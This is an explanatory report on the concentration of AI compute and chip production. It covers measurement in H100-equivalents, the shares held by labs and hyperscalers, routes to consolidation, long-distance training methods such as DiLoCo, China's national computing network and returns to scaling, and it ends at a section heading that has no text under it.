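# Concentrating or dispersing AI computing power and chip production: effects on competition and safety

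## What is being concentrated, and how it is measured

Artificial intelligence models run on specialised chips, whose computing capacity is called compute. A few companies design AI chips, fewer still manufacture them, and most of the finished chips sit in data centres belonging to a few very large technology firms. Concentration is the degree to which a few holders own, use or produce most of the compute or chips. Consolidation means bringing separate holdings under one owner or manager, whether a firm, a state-backed producer or a national project. Its advocates expect less duplicated work and a stronger or safer project, while its critics expect higher prices, slower invention and too much power held by too few. The effects depend first on what is combined, because different parties can own the chips, hold the right to use them and employ the people who know how to use them.

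### Chips and the unit for counting them

An AI chip is a processor that does huge numbers of simple multiplications and additions in parallel. These operations make up most of a neural network's computation. The best-known AI chip is the graphics processing unit (GPU) from the American company Nvidia. Google designs its own, the tensor processing unit (TPU), Amazon designs Trainium, and Huawei in China designs Ascend. One chip is of little use for a large model, so developers link thousands of them inside a data centre and divide each job among them.

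Chips differ so much in speed that counting them is a poor measure of computing power. In *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), the research group Epoch AI converts every stock of chips into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same total peak speed. It divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second at its peak by the H100's figure of 1,979 trillion, then multiplies by the number of chips. 8-bit arithmetic uses coarse numbers, which makes it fast, and it is precise enough for much AI work. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on this measure, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI chose the H100 because it was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024.

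By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold a total of about 20 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Perhaps 16 million of those were running, assuming installation takes about three months. Epoch AI later estimated that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

A chip's speed in use, however, can be much lower than its peak speed. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to serve AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) grew 4.6 times over one year, while 8-bit compute grew only 2.6 times. Two fleets with the same number of H100-equivalents can therefore differ widely in the work they deliver. H100-equivalents also count idle chips in full, and idle chips are part of the case for pooling.

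### Three uses of compute

A frontier lab, meaning a developer that trains models at or near the best current performance, uses compute in three ways. It runs experiments, mostly smaller training runs that test ideas. It does the long, expensive final training runs that produce the models it releases. It also serves users, which takes chip time for every chatbot answer. The industry calls this inference.

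Experiments take a larger share of AI companies' compute than outsiders tend to assume. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, divided its compute about evenly between research and serving in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). In 2024 the research share was higher, and most of it went to experiments rather than final training runs. The figures for Anthropic, the maker of Claude, are in dollars rather than chips. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, according to its stock-market prospectus, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Serving paying customers took at most 27% of that, down from 44% a year earlier, and free access took up to another 7%. At least 66% went to training, research and the company's own use of its models.

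Anthropic describes its compute as a single resource shared across all workloads, so it can shift capacity between research and serving as its priorities change. A lab's total compute therefore limits how much research it can do, and the lab chooses how much of that compute to use for research. Some capacity is less flexible. When a cloud company runs a lab's model for its own customers, the lab may earn revenue from those chips but be unable to use them for research.

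### Four layers

Chip production, chip ownership, chip use and research staff can each be concentrated to a different degree.

Production is the most concentrated layer for which there are figures. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's chips account for over 60% of the world's AI compute. According to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, Nvidia shipped 2.96 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, Google 976,000, AMD 226,000, Amazon 221,000 and Huawei 132,000. These figures count chips by designer. Most designers own no factory and use a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others, such as TSMC in Taiwan or SMIC in China. A country or firm that is strong in design may therefore still depend on someone else's factory.

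Ownership of AI compute is concentrated among the hyperscalers, the few companies with very large fleets of data centres. The five biggest in the United States are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that these five owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It estimates that Google alone held about a quarter, while all Chinese companies combined held just over 5%.

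The exact level is less reliable than the direction. Another Epoch AI post puts the five's share at about two-thirds, up from about 60%. The Chinese figure omits smuggled chips, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that trade data are consistent with more than $3 billion of them reaching China through Malaysia. Shares also depend on what the total includes. Computer Weekly's *Hyperscaler datacentres set to dominate by 2031* reports that hyperscalers ran 48% of all data centre capacity at the end of 2025, but that total includes data centres that have nothing to do with AI.

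The use of chips is distributed quite differently from their ownership. OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they run on. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic has rented mainly from Amazon and Google. Google and Meta each own an enormous number of chips, but their AI labs get only some of them, because the parent companies also need chips to choose advertisements and rank posts and, in Google's case, to rent out.

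A lab may even rent from a direct competitor. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, with about 280,000 H100-equivalents, and part of the larger Colossus 2 nearby. SpaceX owns both, and its AI division, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), develops the rival model Grok. According to SpaceX's prospectus, quoted by Willison (2026), the company was training Grok 5 at Colossus 2 while selling capacity there to Anthropic, and either side could end the agreement on 90 days' notice. Google owns more AI compute than anyone, but it also arranged to rent from SpaceX on a similar scale, taking 110,000 GPUs from October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

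The owners of compute could withdraw it from the companies that use it to build models, so counts of owners and users measure different things. Anthropic's prospectus lists as a risk that its suppliers Amazon, Google and Microsoft also develop competing models, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. Owners and users may be converging. Klein (2026), in *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom*, quotes Anthropic's plans to lease and equip its own data centres to depend less on cloud providers, and expects both Anthropic and OpenAI to become large direct buyers of equipment.

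Research staff are the hardest layer to measure. Epoch AI's explorers count chips, but there is no equivalent unit for researchers. The available evidence comes from hiring. In 2025 Meta already owned about a tenth of the world's AI compute, yet its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, offered top researchers enormous pay packages and promised them more compute per head than any competitor. Meta also spent $15 billion on a deal that brought in the head of the data company Scale AI. It probably would not have spent so much if chips alone were enough to build a frontier lab. But the promise of compute was part of the offer, so the concentration of compute can also affect where researchers work.

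### How much the leading labs use

Labs rarely publish their chip counts, so Epoch AI works from indirect evidence. OpenAI has disclosed the electrical power of its data centres, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts these figures into chip counts using the power draw of Nvidia's different chips and the mix that Nvidia was selling at the time. A separate estimate based on OpenAI's spending on cloud computing gives 1.64 million H100-equivalents, close to the 1.74 million estimated from power. For Anthropic, the main source is a memo about the company by OpenAI, which is a competitor and not a neutral source. The estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs are weakest on the share of the parent company's chips that each lab receives, which Epoch AI admits involves a good deal of guesswork.

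| Lab, December 2025 | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Share of the five | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 28.4% | 809 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 25.8% | 668 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 19.4% | 377 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 16.3% | 264 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 10.0% | 101 |
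| Total | 6,127,000 | | 100% | 2,219 |

The medians and ranges come from Epoch AI, and the last two columns are calculated from them. The ranges for OpenAI and DeepMind overlap so much that either may have been larger.

The five labs together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute, with 6.1 million of the 16 million H100-equivalents in operation, or 38%. This assumes that chips take three months to install. If they take six, the world total drops to about 12 million and the labs' share rises to about half, although the longer delay would also lower the estimates for DeepMind and Meta. The rest serves smaller developers, open-weight models (whose trained parameters anyone can download and run), recommendation systems, and work on images, biology and robots.

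The share has probably risen since. OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2025, while the world's roughly tripled. In an illustration by Epoch AI, the two leading labs start with 20% of the world's compute and keep growing a third faster than the total, which gives them 40% after two and a half years and around 80% after five. This is not a forecast, since it depends on continued funding and chip supply. No estimate for all five labs is as recent as late 2026, but figures for individual labs also suggest a rising share. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple its 2025 bill. By the middle of the year, SpaceXAI had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents for its own use, excluding the part of Colossus that Anthropic had taken.

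### Putting a number on concentration

One of economists' two standard measures of concentration is the concentration ratio, the combined share of the largest few holders. The 71% that five hyperscalers own is a five-firm concentration ratio. This measure is easy to understand, but it does not show how the leaders divide the total. Five firms with 14.2% each would give the same 71% as one firm with 67% and four with 1% each.

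The Herfindahl index mends this by squaring each holder's share before adding them up:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

where each s is a holder's share in per cent. A single owner of everything scores 100², or 10,000, and a crowd of tiny holders scores near zero. Squaring gives large holders extra weight. Dividing 10,000 by the index yields the number of equal holders that would produce the same score, which is often the easiest way to read it.

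The five labs' squared shares in the table sum to about 2,200, the same as for 4.5 labs of equal size. For the five chip designers' shipments in late 2025, the sum is about 4,800, the same as for roughly two designers of equal size. By this measure, the production layer was more than twice as concentrated as the use of computing power among the leading labs.

A merger raises the index by twice the product of the merging labs' shares. If OpenAI and DeepMind combined their compute, the index would rise from about 2,200 to 3,700. If Meta and SpaceXAI combined theirs, it would rise only to about 2,550, though either merger would leave four labs.

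The figure of 2,200 depends heavily on treating those five labs as the whole field. If their shares are measured against all the compute in operation, they contribute only about 325 points combined. Chinese labs are absent because Epoch AI has so far covered only the largest American developers. At the end of 2024, the five labs used about 1.5 million H100-equivalents in total. Over the next year their combined use quadrupled, growing faster than the world's. Compute became more concentrated in the ordinary sense, but the index barely changed because the five labs grew at roughly the same rate.

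Uncertainty in the inputs changes the index fairly little. It rises to about 2,450 with DeepMind at the top of its range and the others at their medians. A more serious problem is that the index omits contracts between the labs. It treats Anthropic as wholly separate from Google and SpaceX, two rivals whose chips it partly runs on.

### Routes to consolidation

Fast growth by the leaders can concentrate compute without anyone consolidating anything. Deliberate consolidation can take several routes, and they move different layers.

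A merger brings together the most resources at once. When one company buys another, as SpaceX did with xAI, the chips, rental contracts and employment contracts all come under one owner, though researchers can still resign. Mergers also happen within a company. In 2023 Google combined its two main AI research groups, DeepMind and Google Brain, which already had the same parent.

Under state allocation, a government decides who may buy chips, or distributes chips it controls, so that a favoured lab grows while others go short. It can do this without buying any companies, and researchers at the other labs stay where they are unless they move to the favoured one. American export controls already allocate chips this way between countries, though their purpose is to deny chips to China rather than to build up one lab.

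Pooling by network connects data centres in different places or under different owners to a common system that schedules their work as if they were one resource. China's national computing network aims to do this. The chips stay where they are and keep the same owners, but control over which job runs where passes to the common system's operator. Any gain has to come from using the same chips more fully.

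In a joint project, several labs or governments commit chips and people to one programme. Besides merger, it is the only route to concentration that aims to bring research staff together, and the members can keep their other businesses. The project may be national, with one state directing its own companies, or international, in which case the members must also agree on who controls the result.

Finally, states could agree by treaty to gather their chips at declared sites, where inspectors could count them and check how they are used. Location and oversight would then be highly concentrated, while use might stay divided among many labs. Chips are fairly dispersed now. By July 2026, Epoch AI had catalogued more than 60 very large AI data centres, finished or under construction. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) gives their combined capacity as about 12 million H100-equivalents,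 or roughly 27% of the world's deployed AI compute, so most of the chips such a treaty would have to cover are elsewhere.

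## Linking scattered data centres into one pool

A pool can use idle chips in two ways. Its scheduler can send each whole job to a data centre that has suitable chips free, so the sites barely need to communicate while the job runs. It can also split one training run between several sites, which lets a developer train a model that no single site has the chips for, but the sites must exchange data throughout the run. When people talk of turning a country's data centres into one giant computer, they mean split runs, which are much harder. China is attempting both on a national scale.

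### What the sites have to share

Within one company, a scheduler can track every chip and move any job. Data centres with different owners each keep their own queue, which can leave chips idle even when there is work for them. Suppose two training runs each need half their chips in one city and half in another. If one run holds its chips in the first city while it waits for chips in the second, and the other run does the reverse, neither can start. *AI大模型跨域训练池化调度技术体系白皮书* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a white paper on cross-site training from Purple Mountain Laboratories in Nanjing, describes a coordinator that prevents this. The coordinator collects the state of every queue, puts all the jobs in one order and has each data centre rearrange its own queue to match. It also translates between priority systems, because a job that ranks as "VIP 3" in one centre may rank as "P2" in another.

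To join such a pool, an owner has to let an outside system delay or interrupt jobs on its machines. Zhou and colleagues think barriers between owners, such as control over data and lack of trust, limit pooling more than differences between chips do.

The links between sites must be fast and lose very little data. Liu Yunjie, the chief scientist of Purple Mountain Laboratories, wrote in an October 2026 article translated by Ginger River Review that on traditional networks, losing more than 0.5% of data packets halves transmission efficiency, and losing more than 1% cuts it almost to zero. Distance also adds a delay that better equipment cannot remove, since light takes about 10 milliseconds to travel 2,000 km through glass fibre. According to *Modeling the Impact of Fiber Latency on Compute-Communication Overlap* (2026), tens to hundreds of kilometres can be enough to leave GPUs waiting for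 data.

How much the sites must send depends on how the developer divides the work:

- In tensor parallelism, several chips share each individual calculation. They must answer one another within microseconds, so they normally sit in the same server.
- In pipeline parallelism, each site holds different layers of the model and passes its intermediate results to the site with the next layers. Zhou and colleagues estimate that a link of some tens of gigabits per second (Gbit/s) is enough.
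- In data parallelism, each site holds a complete copy of the model and trains it on different text. The sites must regularly combine what their copies have learned, and for a cluster of a thousand chips this takes hundreds of Gbit/s.

The sites also need compatible software. *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026) describes institutions whose GPUs sit behind firewalls, vary in memory from site to site, and run software that no single operator controls.

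### Exchanging updates less often

Data parallelism suits distant sites only if they can exchange updates rarely. For a model with 100 billion parameters at 2 bytes each, one full update is 200 gigabytes, or 1,600 gigabits, and takes 4 seconds to cross a 400 Gbit/s link. In ordinary data parallelism, the sites exchange an update after every training step. If each step takes 10 seconds of computing (an assumed figure) and the chips wait during the exchange, they sit idle for 4 of every 14 seconds.

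The DiLoCo family of methods, which Google DeepMind researchers developed, lets each site train alone for hundreds of steps between exchanges of updates. If each step takes about 10 seconds and each exchange idles the chips for 4 seconds, sites that exchange every 500 steps lose only 4 seconds in about every 5,000.

| Link speed | Time per exchange | Time spent computing, exchange every step | Time spent computing, exchange every 500 steps |
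|---|---|---|---|
| 400 Gbit/s | 4 s | 71% | 99.9% |
| 100 Gbit/s | 16 s | 38% | 99.7% |
| 5 Gbit/s | 320 s | 3% | 94% |

Long-distance links of 100 Gbit/s exist. China Daily reports that in a test of China's experimental network CENI, 72 terabytes of telescope data travelled from Guizhou to Hubei in 1.6 hours, which works out at 100 Gbit/s. The bottom row matters more for pooling, because ordinary connections between data centres can reach 5 Gbit/s.

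A DiLoCo run starts every site from the same parameters, θ. Each site trains for H steps on its own data, and site m ends with slightly different parameters, θₘ. The method treats the difference as that site's proposed update and averages the proposals of all M sites:

Δ = [(θ − θ₁) + (θ − θ₂) + … + (θ − θ_M)] ÷ M

A second optimiser, called the outer optimiser, uses Δ to update the shared parameters, and every site starts its next H steps from the new values. The outer optimiser carries over some momentum from earlier updates, which produces a much better model than plain averaging.

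The copies diverge during those H steps, so their average gives a less accurate update than one computed at every step. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) describes this as a trade-off for reducing communication, though it also cites evidence that DiLoCo can match ordinary data parallelism with the same amount of compute.

The basic method also leaves the link idle most of the time, then sends everything at once. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, divides the model into fragments and sends them at different steps. With 50 fragments, the 200-gigabyte update is split into transfers of 4 gigabytes every 10 steps, and the chips can keep computing while a fragment is in transit.

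Both versions still make fast sites wait for slow ones. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a Google team, removes this wait. A central program merges each fragment as soon as a minimum number of sites have sent their updates, and gives more weight to sites that have processed more text. A site that breaks down misses some merges and receives the current parameters when it returns.

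If each chip fails once a year on average, a run on 2.4 million chips has a failure about every 13 seconds. In the team's simulations, a conventional run of that size spent 40% of its time on useful work, even though it could drop broken parts and continue, while a run divided into 16 independent groups spent 86%. With 150,000 chips the figures were 88% and 99%, so the benefit of dividing a run is modest until clusters become much larger.

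### How well split runs work

*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google also trained a 12-billion-parameter model this way, across four regions of the United States connected by links of 2 to 5 Gbit/s. At 2 bytes per parameter, an update for a model of that size is about 24 gigabytes and would take 38 to 96 seconds to send over these links. The run was more than 20 times faster than it would have been with conventional synchronisation. Google's Gemma 4 models averaged 64.1% on a set of benchmarks when trained with Decoupled DiLoCo and 64.4% when trained conventionally. For eight data centres, Google's researchers calculated that the method needs 0.84 Gbit/s, compared with 198 Gbit/s for conventional training.

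These results show that distance need not reduce quality much, at least for a fairly small model. They are weaker evidence about pooling between owners, because Google controlled every site and wrote the software for all of them.

Chinese companies have split larger clusters over shorter distances. In *Real-World Validation of Long-Haul Cross-Datacenter Network for Large Language Model Training*, Lei, Xu and colleagues (2026) used 1,024 GPUs in two data centres 120 km apart and kept the performance loss to 3%. Much of the work, which came from China Telecom and Huawei, went into controlling traffic on the link, for example by sending the most urgent packets first. *GeoPipe* (2025) describes a smaller system of 64 Huawei Ascend chips in three data centres, connected by an optical network designed to lose no packets.

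Developers with the largest clusters still prefer to keep their chips close together. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes a cluster too big for one building, so its designers linked several neighbouring buildings in one fast network. Limited electricity and GPU supply are the main pressures to spread further. *CrossPipe* (2025) cites local limits on power and the difficulty of renting a large block of GPUs in any one region.

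### The 98% result

The best-known claim for long-distance training is that Chinese sites 2,000 km apart reached 98% of a single site's efficiency. When the claim first circulated in December 2025, Gizmodo (2025) described this efficiency as a feature of a new network that spans 40 cities and 55,000 km of optical fibre. Liu repeated the claim in his October 2026 article.

The source is very probably the white paper by Zhou and colleagues, which came from Liu's laboratory four months earlier and reports 97.95% over the same distance. The test used 24 Nvidia H20 GPUs, a relatively slow chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. The model was a version of the open-weight model Mixtral, enlarged to 101 billion parameters. The two clusters, in Qingyang and Hangzhou, communicated over at least 2,000 km of fibre. The white paper does not give the normal speed of the link.

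It does report several less favourable runs, which vary the batch size (the number of text samples the model processes before each update) and network conditions.

| Run | Batch | Tokens per GPU per second | Share of single-site speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One site | 30 | 337 | 100% |
| Two sites | 30 | 299 | 89% |
| Two sites, sending data while computing | 30 | 318 | 94% |
| Two sites, competing traffic on the link | 30 | 120 | 35% |
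| Two sites, competing traffic, reserved capacity | 30 | 292 | 86% |
| Two sites, link limited to 0.4 Gbit/s | 30 | 111 | 33% |
| One site | 128 | 415 | 100% |
| Two sites | 128 | 407 | 98% |

The 98% figure comes from the runs with the large batch. At the start and end of each step, some chips in a pipeline are idle because their work has not arrived or is already finished. A bigger batch makes this idle time a smaller share of the step. Developers cannot enlarge the batch indefinitely, because beyond some point further increases stop helping the model to learn.

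The network matters even more. Competing traffic cut the speed by 60%, and reserving capacity for the training run restored nearly all of the lost speed. So the result depends on a network that can guarantee capacity to one user, which the ordinary internet does not do.

The test also did not include the hardest kind of exchange. The 24 GPUs formed a single pipeline, so the sites passed intermediate results to each other and never had to combine whole copies of the model. Zhou and colleagues keep data parallelism inside one data centre by design. They also ran two parallel pipelines across the sites, on 32 GPUs, but report no efficiency for that run. Faster chips would spend a larger share of their time waiting on the same link, because they would finish computing sooner. The test is good evidence that a small job can run across 2,000 km of well-managed fibre, but it gives little evidence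 about a run on 10,000 chips, and linking 40 cities is far harder than linking two sites.

### Mixing different chips

China's data centres hold several makes of chip because American export controls have made Nvidia's best products scarce and several domestic companies sell their own designs. Each make has its own libraries for arithmetic and communication, so software written for one may not run on another. The chips also differ in speed. In a pipeline, each chip waits for the one before it, so a slow chip with too many layers of the model to process holds up all the others.

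Zhou and colleagues handle differences in speed by measuring each chip's computing power, memory and communication, then giving the slower chips fewer or less demanding layers. Their system also selects a suitable software package for each type of chip. They tested it by adding four Chinese BI-150 cards to the 24 Nvidia H20s, so Nvidia chips still made up most of the pool. With 17% more cards, the mixed pool processed 11% more samples per second than the 24 H20s alone at one site, which is 95% of the single-site speed per card.

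DiLoCo offers another way to mix chips, since each site trains alone for long periods and only the parameters have to match. Douillard reports that runs combining two generations of Google's TPU matched the quality of runs on one type. But both generations come from the same company and use the same software, so mixing them poses fewer problems than mixing Nvidia and Huawei chips.

The mix of chips in China may become more varied. The investment plan reported in June 2026 would require Chinese suppliers to provide at least 80% of the core technology, and nine domestic chips from several companies had passed a security review in May. How far these chips can replace Nvidia's depends on the output of Huawei and its foundry, SMIC.

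### China's national computing network

In February 2022 China launched Eastern Data, Western Computing, a programme to send data from crowded eastern cities to be processed in western regions with cheap power and cool weather. It has since created eight national hubs and ten clusters of data centres. Data centres in Inner Mongolia pay about 0.33 yuan per kilowatt-hour for electricity, against 0.76 to 0.80 around Beijing and Shanghai, according to Global Times' *Inner Mongolia accelerates computing power network construction to boost AI, digital economy*.

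Provincial governments competed for the investment with subsidies, tax breaks and cheap rent, and some built data centres without having been chosen as hubs. Shaanxi, for example, built 22 large data centres in the hope of becoming a hub, according to *Abundant electricity isn't enough* in The Strategist, which is published by an Australian policy institute. State spending on computing centres rose from about 2.4 billion yuan in 2023 to 24.7 billion in 2024, according to a Reuters review of procurement documents published in Malay Mail in July 2025. A project manager told Reuters that investors and local governments had built without considering real demand because they expected the state to buy the capacity.

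Zhou and colleagues write that many Chinese companies stopped training their own general-purpose models after DeepSeek released its models for free in early 2025, leaving data centres without tenants they had counted on. By mid-2025, the industry ministry had licensed at least 7,000 computing centres. Four sources told Reuters that utilisation was about 20 to 30%. Investors and local governments had cancelled more than 100 projects in 18 months, compared with 11 in 2023.

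Beijing responded by restricting construction and planning to pool computing power. The state planning agency reviewed the sector and banned local governments from taking part in small projects. The government restated its minimum utilisation rate of 60% and ruled out new large data centres in cities where existing ones ran below 50%. Xi Jinping asked provincial leaders whether every province really had to develop AI and computing power. The industry ministry and the three state telecoms companies worked on a common platform to sell surplus computing power, with standard connections between public data centres by 2028.

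In April 2026, China's leadership made computing one of six national infrastructure networks, alongside water and electricity. In June, The Next Web's *China is drafting a $295bn plan to build AI data centres* (2026), citing Bloomberg, described a draft plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan over five years. The plan would join the country's scattered facilities into one grid by 2028, and two state telecoms firms, China Mobile and China Telecom, would run most of the grid. Government debt would fund most of the plan. American companies were planning to spend about $725 billion on AI in 2026 alone, so the Chinese plan is more unusual for its central coordination than for its size.

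In October 2026 the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued guidelines calling for an integrated national computing network. A week later, on October 16, Xi visited the computing hub of Ulanqab in Inner Mongolia. He praised the region's progress but warned against disorderly expansion and "involution-style" competition, a Chinese term for rivalry that exhausts competitors without benefiting any of them. The leadership evidently still feared a repeat of the overbuilding while pushing for a much larger network.

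By then the government could at least monitor most of the computing power it wanted to pool. The industry ministry announced in September that it was monitoring computing power nationwide in a coordinated way, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026). More than 70 transmission channels connected the hubs with important regions. Xinhua's *China's integrated computing network spurs new industrial opportunities* (2026) reports that the national platform listed over 2,000 computing products. A catalogue helps buyers find idle chips, but it falls far short of a single scheduler that can place any job on any suitable machine. He Baohong, the chief engineer of a research academy under the ministry, said in September that attention was only now moving from building facilities to whether anyone could find, schedule and use them.

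### How much idle capacity a pool can recover

If a pool raised utilisation from 25% to the government's 60%, the same chips would do 60 ÷ 25 = 2.4 times as much useful work. Two things can reduce this gain. Some idle chips may suit none of the waiting jobs, and jobs that run far from their users or across several sites may run more slowly. If f is the share of the extra work that the pool manages to place, and e is the efficiency with which that work runs, then

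gain = 1 + 1.4 × f × e

where 1.4 is the extra 35 percentage points divided by the original 25. If everything finds a place and runs at full speed, the gain is 2.4. An efficiency of 89%, as in the white paper's basic two-site run, lowers it only to 2.24. If the pool can place only half of the extra work, the gain falls to 1.7, and with a quarter it falls to 1.35. Finding suitable work for the idle chips therefore matters much more than raising the efficiency of long-distance training from 89% to 98%.

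Assigning work to data centres is also China's main difficulty. At a conference in Shanghai in November 2026, Zheng Zheng, a manager at a local network company, said that surpluses and shortages of computing power existed at the same time because of mismatches in chip type, time and place (Yicai Global, *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say*, 2026).

A pool helps most by connecting customers in the east, where power is short, to data centres in regions with cheap power but too few customers. Training runs and other jobs that don't need an immediate answer can move west with little harm, but services that do are harder to move. The government wanted delays of at most 20 milliseconds by 2025, but many western data centres missed that target.

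Computing capacity is tight at peak hours and idle at others, which is more a pricing problem than a network problem. Zheng noted that there is no cheaper off-peak rate to persuade customers to wait. Moving jobs between regions helps little if every region is busy at the same hours.

The mismatch of type is probably the hardest to fix. Training a large model takes a big cluster of similar chips with fast connections, while serving users often takes only small groups of chips. CAICT's *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025), a study by the academy where He works, states that training a large foundation model requires a cluster of 10,000 high-end chips. It considers small and medium-sized centres suitable for serving users and for training models of around 10 billion parameters or fewer. Much of the idle capacity is in small centres, and linking them over a network does not create the kind of large, fast-connected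 cluster that a frontier lab is looking for.

The meaning of the 25% figure also matters. Zheng distinguishes between installed chips, rented chips and chips steadily doing useful work. Suppose owners have installed 90% of their chips, customers rent 55% of those, and the rented chips do useful work half the time. Overall utilisation is then about 25%. If a pool found customers for 90% of the installed chips, utilisation would rise to about 40%, roughly 1.6 times the original level. To reach 60%, customers would also have to keep their rented chips busy about three-quarters of the time.

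A scheduler that counts rented chips as taken cannot assign them to anyone else, even when they are idle. Fang Lei, the chairman of the Chinese cloud company DataCanvas, says that most customers other than developers of foundation models struggle to use more than 20% of their GPU capacity in a single line of business. He compares them to people who hire a car for a month and drive it for two or three days. His remedy, as Wang and Yang (2026) report in *九章云极董事长方磊*, is to charge by the amount of computing used. He sells that service, but his reasoning is sound, because customers who pay only for what they use have no reason to hold on to idle chips.

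The 20 to 30% figure is a 2025 estimate from unnamed sources, and The Strategist applies it only to some of the western data centres. If underused centres held a third of the country's chips and the rest already ran at 60%, raising all of them to 60% would increase the computing power in use nationally by only 24%. Demand has also grown since. A manager at Tencent told the Shanghai conference that demand was growing three times as fast as supply. That growth could fill some of the idle centres without a national scheduler.

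New chips raised China's AI computing capacity 2.8-fold in the year to June 2026, to 2,185 exaflops (each a billion billion operations per second). That is more than pooling could add, even in theory, by improving utilisation. The government aims to reach 9,800 exaflops by 2030, 4.5 times the June figure. The gains from new chips and pooling multiply, and pooling would become more valuable if a chip shortage slowed construction.

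The pool would probably benefit smaller users most. Zhou and colleagues designed their system for companies that adapt an existing model to their own needs, a job that might take a few dozen chips for three days. They expect developers of large general-purpose models to keep choosing at most three data centres with the same owner and the same chips, preferably in the same city. China is building separately for those developers. In July 2026 the company Sugon completed a cluster of 100,000 AI chips in Zhengzhou, and Global Times' *Small build, massive computing* (2026) reports that it fits in a single building.

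## What a project gains by absorbing its rivals' computing power

China's national pool mostly helps users who can work with whatever chips are idle. A frontier lab that takes over a competitor's compute instead gets large clusters that were already training and running the rival's models. How far this moves the lab ahead depends on how fast a model improves as its developer uses more compute. The improvement is generally slow but predictable.

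### What more compute buys

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text. Its loss measures how wrong the predictions are, so a lower loss is better. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models of different sizes and fitted a formula to the results:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28

L is the loss, N the number of parameters in the model, and D the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in its training text. Even a perfect predictor would have a loss of 1.69, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. The second term is the loss from the model being too small, and the third is the loss from too little training text.

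Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so a developer with more compute can afford a bigger model, more text, or both. If the developer divides the compute C between them in the best way, the formula simplifies to

L = 1.69 + K ÷ C^0.15

where K is a constant. Each doubling of compute then removes about 10% of the avoidable loss, the part above 1.69. Halving the avoidable loss takes about 90 times the compute. Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) found errors in the original fit, and their corrected figures bring this down to about 50 times.

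With 3.5 times the compute, a lab would remove 18 to 20% of its avoidable loss. Another 3.5-fold increase would remove the same percentage of the smaller remaining loss, but the lab would have to add 3.5 times as many chips as it did the first time. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud et al., 2023) suggests that returns diminish because a model learns the most common patterns first, and each later pattern is rarer and improves fewer of its predictions.

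Loss is only a rough guide to usefulness, since a modest fall can decide whether a model completes a long task or goes astray halfway through. Much recent progress has also come from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours measuring the returns. They fitted an S-shaped curve:

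R = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^b)

R is the model's success rate, which starts at R₀ and approaches a ceiling, R_max. C_mid is the compute that takes the model halfway to the ceiling, and b sets how steep the curve is. Suppose b is 1 and a lab has reached the halfway point. Multiplying its compute by 3.5 takes the model 78% of the way from R₀ to the ceiling, and multiplying it by 3.5 again takes the model 92% of the way. Khatri and colleagues found that the ceiling differs between training methods. A lab that absorbs a rival's chips moves further along its own curve, but if the rival has a better method, learning it could be worth more than the chips.

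A developer can also use more compute when running a model, by letting it reason for longer or try several answers. *How Well Does RL Scale?* (Ord, 2025) estimates from OpenAI's published charts that reinforcement learning needs about 10,000 times the compute to match the improvement from using 100 times as much compute when running the model. By that estimate, 3.5 times as much compute for reinforcement learning improves a model about as much as letting it think 1.9 times as long.

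Longer thinking uses extra compute for every answer, though, and how far it makes up for differences in training varies. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives Google's model the same score as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, but Argon used an average of 62,000 output tokens per task and Astra used 27,000. The comparison is loose because tokens from different models need different amounts of compute.

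Finally, a lab with more computing power can run more experiments. Epoch AI calculates that a million H100-equivalents could support dozens of simultaneous training runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. More experiments can lead to better methods, which the loss formula leaves out because it holds the method fixed.

### The gain in months

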